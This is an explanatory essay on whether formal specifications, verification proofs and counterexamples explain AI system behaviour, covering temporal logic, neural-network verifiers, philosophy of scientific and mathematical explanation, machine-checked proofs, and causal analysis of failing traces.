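# Formal specification and verification as explanations of AI systems

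## What are a formal specification, a verification and an explanation?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system must do and for proving whether it does. Computer scientists began proving small programs correct by hand in the 1960s, and companies have since adopted automatic versions for circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. More recently, researchers have applied formal methods to AI systems, including image classifiers, learned robot controllers and agents that plan with large language models.

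A formal specification is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so that a machine can check it. Verification means showing that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a given specification. Some researchers also offer specifications, proofs and examples of failure as explanations of how an AI system behaves. This conflates three questions: whether a statement about the system is true, whether it explains why the system behaves as it does, and whether a person can use it. Computer scientists designed formal methods to answer the first question. Whether a proof also explains anything is a newer and more contested question.

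### States, traces and temporal logic

A state is a snapshot of everything the analysis tracks at one moment. A trace is a sequence of states, usually infinite because an operating system or a banking network, for example, is not meant to halt. Ordinary logic can describe a single state ("the robot is moving"), and temporal logic adds operators to describe what happens along a trace. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis credit Amir Pnueli with the idea of using temporal logic for programs that run indefinitely. Pnueli used the operators "always" and "eventually". Adding "next" and "until" gives the language now known as linear temporal logic, or LTL.

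| Operator | Written | True at a point in a trace when |
|---|---|---|
| always | G p | p holds now and at every later state |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later state |
| next | X p | p holds at the very next state |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every state before then |

The formula G(near → X stopped) means "always, if the robot is near a person, then at the next step it is stopped". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same pattern for software agents, G(tool_call → X verify_output), which requires an agent to check a tool's output immediately after every call.

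LTL measures time in steps and has no units for seconds or metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time interval. The robot's rule could be written in STL as G[0,60](distance < 1 → F[0,2] speed < 0.1), which means "at every moment of the first sixty seconds, if the nearest person is less than a metre away, then within two seconds the speed is below 0.1 metres per second". STL also has a numerical interpretation, which gives the margin by which a requirement holds or fails. For example, if a robot must keep its speed below 0.1 metres per second and its highest speed is 0.07, it meets the requirement by a margin of 0.03.

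### Model checking a four-state robot

Suppose an engineer describes a delivery robot with four states. It starts in "moving", and the table lists every step it can take.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| moving | moving, near a person, at the goal |
| near a person | stopped |
| stopped | moving |
| at the goal | at the goal |

The table shows which steps are possible but not how probable they are. Model checking is an automatic search through all behaviours of such a model for one that breaks the specification.

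The first property to check is G(near → X stopped). The search collects every state the robot can reach. From "moving" it can get to "near" and "at the goal", from "near" to "stopped", and from "stopped" back to "moving". The search ends with four states and six transitions. The only transition from "near" leads to "stopped", so the property holds on all of the model's infinitely many traces.

Along with the verdict, a model checker can produce a certificate, which is a record of the successful verification that someone else can check independently. One common kind is an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. Here the set contains all four states, and a second program only needs to confirm that the starting state is in the set, that no transition leads out of it, and that within it every step from "near" goes to "stopped". In a larger model the set would be more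 informative, because it would leave out the bad states that the robot can never reach. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, trace the interest in certificates to the worry that model checkers had become complex enough to contain mistakes of their own.

The property F goal means "eventually the robot is at the goal". One way to check it is to work backwards and compute the states from which the robot must eventually reach the goal. The set starts with only "at the goal", and each round adds any state whose next states are all already in the set. No state is ever added, because each of the others can lead to a state outside the set. "Near" leads to "stopped", "stopped" leads to "moving", and "moving" can lead back to itself instead of to the goal. The robot starts outside the set, so the property fails.

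The evidence for this verdict is a counterexample, a concrete behaviour that breaks the specification. Here it is a trace that repeats "moving" forever. A finite report can describe an infinite failure because, as Emerson and colleagues explain, the failure takes the form of a path ending in a cycle on which the desired fact never holds. To find such cycles, many LTL tools translate the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts only violating traces, combine it with the model, and search the result for a cycle.

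The robot can also fail by repeating the sequence moving, near, stopped forever. An engineer would treat the two failures differently, since one suggests a navigation fault and the other a busy corridor. A tool that stops at its first counterexample reports only one of them. Despite both counterexamples, some path leads to the goal from every state in the table. Branching-time logics can express this weaker guarantee because they can distinguish what is possible from what is inevitable, but LTL cannot, because its formulas describe single traces.

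Four states are easy to search, but the number of states multiplies when components run side by side. Ten such robots have 4¹⁰ joint states, a little over a million. Specialists call this the state explosion problem. Compact representations of large sets of states have helped a great deal, and Emerson and colleagues report checking systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. However, these methods depend on regularities in the design.

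### Safety and liveness

The robot's two properties belong to different classes, which Lamport (1977) named safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in the set.

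"Always, if near then next stopped" is a safety property. Once the robot has been near a person and kept moving, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and a monitor can identify the step at which it occurred. "Eventually goal" is a liveness property. No finite log can prove a violation, because even after a million steps the robot could still reach the goal on the next one. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. "Reach the goal within 30 steps" is violated if the robot has not reached the goal by step 30.

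Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Moving until at the goal" requires a robot to keep moving until it arrives (safety) and to arrive eventually (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Both kinds matter in practice because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies its safety properties. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its charging station avoids collisions but makes no deliveries.

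### The wrong requirement and the wrong model

Verification takes the specification as given. Validation is the separate task of judging whether the specification captures what people want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, follow an engineering standard that describes validation as judging whether the product "solves the right problems". For example, the robot provably stops whenever it comes near a person, but it moves again one step later, whether or not the person has stepped aside. The formula is true of the model, but presumably no one who wrote it intended this behaviour.

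A natural repair is G(near → X(stopped U clear)), which requires the robot, after coming near someone, to stay stopped until the path is clear. The model has no fact called "clear", so the engineer must extend it. The new formula is also flawed, because "until" requires the path to clear at some point. If a person stood still forever, a robot that behaved correctly would still violate the formula. Such mistakes are easy to make, and a verifier does not catch them because it checks only against the formula it is given. Dantas and colleagues call the result of checking a wrong formula "false assurance". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Hurley and colleagues quote, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

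The other gap lies between a system and its model. The proof covers only the table of transitions, not the robot's wheels, battery and camera. If the camera misses a person, the software still registers "moving" while the robot is near someone, and the proved property offers no protection. The model can also allow behavior that the real robot can't produce, as in the counterexample where the robot moves forever, which ignores the battery. In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis asks that models be faithful, meaning that a checkable relation between the model and the system ensures that every property proved for the model also holds for the system. Engineers can generate such models for circuits almost directly from the design. This is harder for software, and for a machine that acts in the physical world the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment.

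### What changes with a neural network

A hand-written robot program might contain a variable named "distance to person" and a line that cuts the motors when its value falls below one metre. A programmer chose both, and a reader can connect them to the requirement. A neural network contains no such line. It passes numbers through layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody assigns meanings to individual weights. VGG-16, an image classifier used as a test case for verification tools, has 138 million weights.

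A neural network is an exactly defined function, so a verifier can prove statements about its inputs and outputs even if nobody knows what its weights stand for. The most common such statement is local robustness, which means that no permitted change to a given input alters the network's decision. For a classifier f, an input x₀ and a tolerance ε, local robustness requires f(x) = f(x₀) for every x whose components each differ from the corresponding components of x₀ by at most ε.

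*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses small colour images with 3,072 input values and ε = 1/255, which lets each value move up or down by one brightness step. Even if only whole steps count, one image has up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, far too many to test one at a time. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of that one image, and it can hold even when the network's answer is wrong. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image may also miss the pedestrian in every variant.

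A toy network shows how a verifier can handle so many inputs at once. The network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the verifier has to prove that the output stays below 1.5. A quick method computes the range of each term separately. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2 and cannot confirm the claim. But the claim is true, because the two terms are never both positive. The verifier can prove the claim by splitting the input range at zero. On each half, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. Several of the strongest current tools are based on this alternation of bounding and splitting, called branch and bound. Splitting can require a lot of computation, since each further ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

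A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. The range method is sound because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. A complete verifier settles every question if given enough time, which the range method alone does not. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on tools that differ in both respects. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample, tries to prove the property with bounds, and answers "unknown" if neither works. It is incomplete by design. SobolBox samples the input space and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. When it reports that a property holds, its developer describes the answer as high-confidence but unsound, since a violation may lie between the samples. The developers of a third tool, PyRAT, described it in the 2025 report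 as sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. Even a complete tool may leave a competition problem unsettled, because every problem has a time limit.

The scoring reflects how much the field cares about soundness, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and a loss of 150 for a wrong answer. A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of programming errors. A team at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Users of any such tool have reason to want evidence that a separate program can check.

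Soundness, like the robot's proof, applies only to a model. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, whereas computers run networks with rounded ones. An output very close to a decision boundary can differ between software implementations. The organisers therefore test each counterexample on one fixed implementation, so the verdict is reproducible but still depends on that implementation.

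Local robustness is also an open-loop property, meaning it concerns one pass through the network. In a closed loop, the network's output moves the robot, the movement changes the next input, and the specification covers the whole trace. Proving a closed-loop property, such as that the robot keeps a safe distance over several minutes, requires a model of the robot's motion as well as of the network.

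### Explanations

An explanation, as a working definition, is an answer to a why-question that its audience can use. Philosophers disagree about what makes an answer explanatory, but even this loose definition requires more than a verdict. The certificate for the robot establishes that it always stops after coming near someone, but a passer-by who asks why it stopped just now wants to hear that a person came near and that otherwise it would have driven on. Baier and colleagues similarly argue that model checking provides knowledge *that* a system meets or violates its specification, justified by a certificate or counterexample, but usually little understanding of *why* it behaves as it does. They look for that understanding in causal links between events and outcomes.

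Whether an answer is usable depends on who asks and for what purpose. A set of invariant states may be what an engineer needs but mean nothing to a passer-by. For people who must judge whether a specification matches their intentions, Hurley and colleagues set a demanding standard, the ability to predict what the system will do. They also suggest that logic looks promising here because a formula, unlike a network's weights, can refer to things people already have words for, such as "near" and "stopped". This argument concerns what formulas make possible, and only experiments with people can show whether readers benefit.

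Why-questions also differ in scope. Some concern one decision, such as why the robot stopped at this corner. Others, such as why the robot sometimes never arrives, concern the whole policy, the rule by which a system chooses an action in every situation. Baier and colleagues make a related distinction between backward analysis, which looks for the causes of an event that has happened, and forward analysis, which examines at design time how events could affect the outcome across all contingencies. Answering one kind of question does not necessarily answer the other. The pixels that determined the output for one image may have no bearing on the next. Conversely, if the engineer adds a transition from "moving" to "stopped" for a low battery, the formula G(near → X stopped) still holds in every situation, but it no longer explains to the passer-by why the robot in front of them has stopped.

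## Does proving that a system meets its specification explain what it does?

Baier and colleagues distinguish knowing *that* a property holds from understanding *why* it holds, and they take understanding to be knowledge of causes. They acknowledge in a footnote that philosophers dispute this view, but set the dispute aside. The dispute matters for verification because, on the most influential twentieth-century account of scientific explanation, a proof nearly counts as an explanation by definition.

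### Explaining as deducing

That account comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* proposes that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws, usually together with particular conditions. In one of its examples, the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly before rising when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these conditions and laws entail the drop and then the rise.

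Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. The fact must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, and the premises must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "involving laws". It suggests the following argument for treating proofs as explanations:

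1. To explain a fact is to deduce it from true, testable premises, at least one of which is a general law.
2. A verification deduces a property from a model's starting state and transition rules.
3. The transition rules are general laws of the system's behaviour, and they are true.
4. Therefore, a successful verification explains why the system has the property.

The second premise is fairly safe. A model checker searches instead of writing out a derivation, but a certificate such as the delivery robot's inductive invariant supplies one. The conclusion is a general pattern instead of a single event, but Hempel and Oppenheim also count the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws as an explanation.

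Single events also fit the model. Suppose the robot was near a person at one step and stopped at the next. The proved formula G(near → X stopped) can serve as the law, "it was near a person" is the condition, and "it stopped" follows. Hempel and Oppenheim add that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have predicted the event. The proved formula meets this requirement. Hurley and colleagues also use the ability to predict as the standard of understanding for people who read specifications.

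The third premise is weaker. If the model is unfaithful to the robot, the proof is still valid, but its premises are false, so it explains nothing about the robot. The transition rules must also be laws, not accidents. Hempel's example of an accident, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, this does not explain why any member is bald. A transition table that an engineer derives from the robot's program plausibly describes how the robot must behave, but a table compiled from a month of logs might only record what happened to occur that month. Philosophers have not agreed on what separates laws from accidents in general.

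### Valid deductions that explain nothing

Most critics have attacked the first premise. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. Anyone can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. But anyone can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and the same law. That deduction meets all four requirements, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres tall.

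The four-state robot has the same asymmetry. In its table, only the state "near a person" leads to "stopped", so if the robot is stopped now, it must have been near a person one step ago. The deduction is valid, but nobody would say that the person came near because the robot stopped afterwards. A verifier can prove the statement in either direction, but its verdict doesn't show which direction is explanatory.

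The philosopher Wesley Salmon found a different flaw, which is that a sound argument can rely on an irrelevant fact. In his example, all males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, and therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument uses its general premise, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. In the same way, if the delivery robot is blue, an engineer can prove G((near and blue) → X stopped) and deduce from it that this blue robot will stop. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so checking validity gives an engineer no reason to remove "blue" from the formula.

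Verification researchers met a version of this problem and developed two checks for it, which Baier and colleagues describe as early examples of causal reasoning in the field. Vacuity checking looks for properties that hold for a trivial, unintended reason. If the robot's table had no route into "near a person", G(near → X stopped) would be true only because the robot was never near a person. Tools detect such cases by making small changes to the specification and seeing whether the verdict changes. Coverage checking changes the system instead. If an engineer flips "stopped" to false in the state that follows "near", the formula fails, so the proof depended on that fact. Flipping "stopped" to true in the state "at the goal" leaves the formula true, so the proof didn't depend on the original value there.

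The philosopher Michael Strevens includes a similar filter in his theory of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the theory, an explanation is still a deduction, but the deduction must run in the same direction as the causes, which rules out explaining a pole's height by its shadow. One then removes or weakens every premise that the conclusion does not need. An explanation of why a window broke omits most of the physical detail, because that detail affects only how the glass shattered, not whether it did. On Strevens's theory, a proof that a system meets its specification could be an explanation if it followed the causal order and contained nothing superfluous, but verifiers do not guarantee either condition.

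### Two controllers and one proof

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. A good explanation also lets people work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". If John Jones stopped taking the pills, he would still not get pregnant, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Tilting the ground under the shadow would change the shadow's length but not the pole's height, so the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height.

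Causal generalisations also differ in the range of changes under which they hold. Hooke's law, for example, relates the stretch of a spring to the force with which it pulls back, but it fails if the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. Woodward uses the term "invariance" for the range of interventions under which a generalisation continues to hold.

A thought experiment shows what this adds to a proof. In a warehouse, yellow stripes mark the floor around each packing station. Controller A stops the robot when a person detector detects someone. Controller B stops the robot when a camera pointed at the floor detects yellow stripes. The engineer who models the warehouse assumes that people stand only at packing stations and that every station is always staffed. In the model, then, the robot is near a person exactly when it is near yellow stripes.

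| Person nearby | Marking nearby | Possible in the model | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stops | stops |
| no | no | yes | drives on | drives on |
| yes | no | no | stops | drives on |
| no | yes | no | drives on | stops |

The controllers differ only in the last two rows, which the model leaves out, so both produce the same four-state transition table. A model checker that receives only this table and the formula G(near → X stopped) must return the same verdict and certificate for both robots. But after a cleaning crew scrubs the stripes off the floor, only the robot with controller A still stops for people.

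Before the cleaning, someone might have asked why each robot had just stopped. On the deductive account, each stopped because it was near a person and it always stops after coming near one. On Woodward's account, this explanation is wrong for controller B, because putting a person in an unmarked aisle would have made no difference. Vacuity and coverage checks would not have revealed the problem either, because they use the same table and formula for both controllers and so give the same results.

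A defender of verification has two good replies. The first is that the engineer can enlarge the model. If the engineer adds people in unmarked places, controller A passes and controller B fails with a counterexample. A verifier can thus answer a what-if question once someone asks it, and an engineer who repeated the exercise with many altered models would collect much of the information that Woodward wants from an explanation. But the engineer has to know which alterations to try. This engineer left out people in unmarked places because it seemed obvious that there were none, and a successful proof gives no reason to reconsider that assumption.

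The other reply is to start from the controllers' programs instead of the finished table. To prove that controller A stops for people, the engineer must assume that the detector works, while the proof for controller B must assume that the camera works and that everyone stands near a marking. A reader who sees that last assumption learns what the robot's safety depends on. So two proofs of the same formula can differ in how much they explain, and the thought experiment counts against bare verdicts and table-level certificates more than against proofs in general. But this reply depends on programs with readable parts. If engineers trained a neural network on recordings in which people always stood on markings, either rule would fit the data, and no line of code would show which one the network had learned.

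### Explanatory proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians and philosophers have long argued over which proofs explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics*, Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically correct, but only the second gives the reason. Proclus, who wrote a commentary on Euclid in late antiquity, applied the distinction to Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid extends one side of the triangle and reasons about the exterior angle. Proclus objected that the exterior angle is only a "sign", since the sum is the same if nobody extends the side. A proof about controller A that relied on the floor marking would have the same defect, because even if the proof were valid in the model, controller A stops with or without the marking.

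Woodward's test is hard to apply in mathematics, because nobody can intervene on a triangle to change the sum of its angles. Philosophers have therefore had to look at the proofs themselves to find what makes some of them explanatory. Marc Lange's example uses the digits on a calculator, which form three rows: 789, 456 and 123. Reading any row, column or main diagonal in either direction and then back again gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 159951. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, much as a model checker's exhaustive search proves a property, but it leaves the result looking like a coincidence.

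A short algebraic proof removes that impression. The three digits in every line are evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 37 × (3,003a + 330d). This proof shows what the sixteen cases have in common. It also covers cases that are not on the keypad, such as the digits 2, 4 and 6, which give 246642, or 37 × 6,666.

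Mark Steiner started the modern debate about explanatory proofs in 1978. He proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes its subject from related things, and that varying this property produces proofs of related theorems. Michael Resnik and David Kushner replied in 1987 that there is no absolute division between proofs that explain and proofs that don't, because whether a proof explains depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu thought this reply relied too much on Resnik and Kushner's own intuitions. They tested Steiner's theory on a proof from real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory, and found that the theory could not account for it. Steiner's theory is no longer popular, according to *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, and Lange doubts that mathematical explanations follow any general pattern.

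Verification researchers therefore cannot borrow an agreed test of whether a proof explains its result. Some working mathematicians do distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that don't, even when this means giving up an efficient technique. In a book published in 1979, the geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use a technique that carries results over from the real numbers to similar number systems. He objected that proofs using it "may logically prove a result but they do not explain it".

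### Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody has read

In 2026 the difference between the two kinds of knowledge became a practical problem for mathematicians. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the AI model Claude. The original hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no paper for people to read. By the next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. There is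 a written version, but it would not help much because it is about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that before accepting even that a theorem is true, a reader must compare the formal statement with the theorem it is supposed to express. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released several hundred mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

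A readable paper alongside the code does not necessarily supply the missing explanation. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) consider an AI system that has to translate a written proof into Lean and succeeds when Lean accepts the result. The system can succeed by proving the theorem with a different argument, so the written proof could still contain an error. Bastounis and colleagues report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Similarly, if a developer publishes a proof about an AI controller together with a fluent account of how the controller works, the proof does not support the account unless someone has connected the two.

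STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their results as well as prove them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worries about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference, every submission needs a video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work in person. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the key ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. The paper must still contain every proof, but reviewers may reject it for a poor talk alone.

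The committee calls its policies experiments, and it will not announce its decisions until February 2027. The video requirement has gaps. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and many may not, because STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the talk, so a well-rehearsed speaker could pass without understanding much. Reviewers also cannot ask questions during a recording, and questions tend to expose shallow understanding. Still, the rule treats correctness and understanding as separate achievements that need separate evidence.

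### When a guarantee may be enough

Some people would say that correctness is what counts. The organisations that checked the Riemann proof declared "full confidence" in it, as Landymore reports, without claiming to understand it. Before the check was complete, Konstantin Kakaes predicted in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. They can use the theorem in their own work as soon as they accept the proof.

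Similarly, a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of mechanisms. Patients benefit from such a drug even if no one finds the mechanism.

The argument seems even stronger for certification, where an official has to decide whether a system may operate. A proof covers every case in the model, including cases that no explanation would mention. An independent program can check a proof certificate, so the official doesn't have to trust the manufacturer. An explanation is harder to audit, and a persuasive one can be false. A checked proof that a robot always stops for people would be a better basis for a licence than a clear account of how it usually decides to stop.

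In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede reject the first step of this reasoning, at least for mathematics. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that standard, the 17 million lines are not yet a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since withholding it does not make the theorem any less certain. But it is also a dispute about what mathematics is for. If mathematicians want proofs in order to learn from them, a guarantee that the theorem is true gives them only part of what they want. The objection has less force for certification, because a certifying official is not trying to learn from the proof.

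The two controllers do raise a difficulty for officials. Both robots are equally safe while the stripes stay on the floor and people stay at the packing stations, so an official who licensed both on the strength of the proof would have made no mistake. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hold permanently, while the robot's guarantee lasts only as long as the conditions in its model. An official could deal with this without understanding the controllers in any depth, by attaching those conditions to the licence and having someone monitor them. Controller B's licence would require the warehouse to keep the stripes freshly painted, but to write that condition, someone would first have to discover that the robot is looking at the floor.

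## What do counterexamples and causes add to a verdict?

When a property fails, a model checker returns a trace. The delivery robot's counterexample to F goal, which repeats "moving" forever, proves that the failure is possible and gives the engineer a concrete case to study. But a raw trace lists every value of every signal at every step, and most of those values may have nothing to do with the failure. It also doesn't show what would have prevented the failure. When a property holds, there is no failing trace, so the engineer knows even less about what the result depended on.

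Verification researchers have approached both problems by changing something in the formula, the system or the trace and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Changing the formula or the system

The vacuity and coverage checks from the previous section apply this idea to properties that hold. A vacuity check can replace part of a formula with the least favourable value, usually "false". If the property still holds, it holds vacuously. For a robot that could never be near a person, even G(near → false) would hold, so the requirement to stop would not affect the result. G(near → false) fails in the delivery robot's actual table, so the requirement does affect the result there.

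Vacuous results are common in practice. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, quotes an IBM team that typically saw 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The team said these results always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

In a coverage check, a property covers a state for a given label if flipping that label in that state makes the property fail. For the label "stopped", the robot's property covers only one of the four states, the one that follows "near".

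Both checks can miss parts that matter when a system has backups. In Chockler's example, a request is followed by three grants, and the specification requires that every request is eventually granted. The specification still holds if any one grant is removed, so it covers none of them, although it would fail if all three were missing. The remedy is to test each grant under a contingency, which is a hypothetical change to something else. If the other two grants are removed, whether the specification holds depends on the third.

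### Three conditions for an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built contingencies into a general definition of an actual cause, a minimal set of facts on which an observed outcome depends counterfactually. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that determine each variable's value from the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its equation. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

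- **Factuality:** the facts and the outcome both occurred.
- **Dependence:** the outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of the set meets the other two conditions.

Suppose a faulty delivery robot breaks the rule G(near → X stopped). Its log shows that it was near a person at step 7 and still moving at step 8. The robot was in "rush mode", which blocks the brake. The delivery was also late, and the scheduler blocks the brake for late deliveries whenever rush mode is off. An engineer who can replay the incident could try these changes:

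| Change | Held at its actual value | Does the robot still break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| rush mode off | nothing | yes, because the scheduler blocks the brake |
| rush mode off | scheduler's block (off) | no |
| delivery on time | nothing | yes, because rush mode blocks the brake |
| no person nearby | nothing | no |

Rush mode is an actual cause. It was on when the robot broke the rule, and the failure depends on it once the engineer stops the scheduler from stepping in. It also satisfies minimality, because it is a single fact and the failure still occurs if nothing changes. The person's presence is a simpler cause, because the failure depends on it without any contingency. The late delivery is not a cause, because rush mode was on and the robot would have broken the rule even if the delivery had been on time.

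The dependence condition has several versions because allowing too many contingencies makes almost anything a cause. If the engineer could pretend that rush mode was off, the failure would depend on the late delivery, even though the scheduler never acted. Halpern and Pearl ruled out such cases by requiring that, with the pretended change in place, the outcome still occur when any of the other variables are reset to their actual values. Here, resetting the scheduler's block to "off" lets the robot stop, so the late delivery fails the test. Halpern's 2015 version reaches the same result more simply by allowing only contingencies that actually held.

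The versions still give different results in some cases. If rush mode and the scheduler had each blocked the brake independently, each would be a cause under the older versions, but only the pair would be a cause under the 2015 version. An engineer would have to fix both either way, but the answer to whether rush mode caused the accident would depend on the version.

### Red dots on a failing trace

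*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) applied the definition to a practical problem at IBM. The engineers who verify a chip are usually not the ones who designed it. When a formula fails, they must first find where the trace contradicts it, which can be slow if the trace is long and the formula combines many signals. In one example, the model checker extended its search 20 cycles at a time, so the trace continued well past the failure at cycle 12.

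Their method treats the value of each signal at each step as a separate variable. A value is a cause if changing it would stop the trace from violating the formula, possibly after some other values have changed. For example, suppose a formula requires three signals always to be true and all three are false at the first step. Each false value is a cause, because correcting it would stop the violation once the other two had been corrected. The tool marks such values with red dots. It analyses only the first failure on the trace, which the developers expected to interest users most.

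Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It sometimes marks a value that is not a cause under their definition, as they show for the formula a U (b U c). They report that the dots matched users' intuition in all their examples and substantially sped up the reading of traces, but they did not run an experiment to measure this. IBM made the dots a standard feature of RuleBase PE, its commercial model checker, and Chockler reports that engineers use them extensively. Such use is good evidence that the dots are convenient, but weaker evidence about how well engineers understand the failures.

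The dots show where a trace contradicts a formula, which is not necessarily where the fault lies. On the faulty robot's trace, the method would mark "near" at step 7 and the missing "stopped" at step 8. It could not mark rush mode, because rush mode does not appear in the formula. The method does not analyze the system that produced the trace. This makes it fast and lets it work with any model checker, but the designer still has to find the bug.

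### Comparing a failure with similar runs

Other methods of fault localisation, the search for the part of a system or trace responsible for a failure, compare failing runs with successful ones. Delta debugging, for example, searches for a successful run as similar as possible to the failing one, so that the few remaining differences suggest where to look. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) turns this idea into a definition. Visiting a set of states was a cause of a failure if the failure does not occur in any of the most similar runs that avoid those states. This definition considers only runs that the system allows, whereas the red-dot method may alter a trace into one the system could never produce.

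Their example is a driver who leaves a northbound highway at exit B, drives straight east through a town and meets a traffic jam on the access road at the other side. If similarity means making the same turn at as many steps as possible, the most similar alternatives are leaving one exit earlier or later and driving straight east. Both avoid the jam, so taking exit B was a cause. If similarity instead means sharing the longest possible beginning, every route that stays on the highway past exit B is equally similar, including any that turns back through the town into the same jam. If such a route exists, taking exit B was not a cause.

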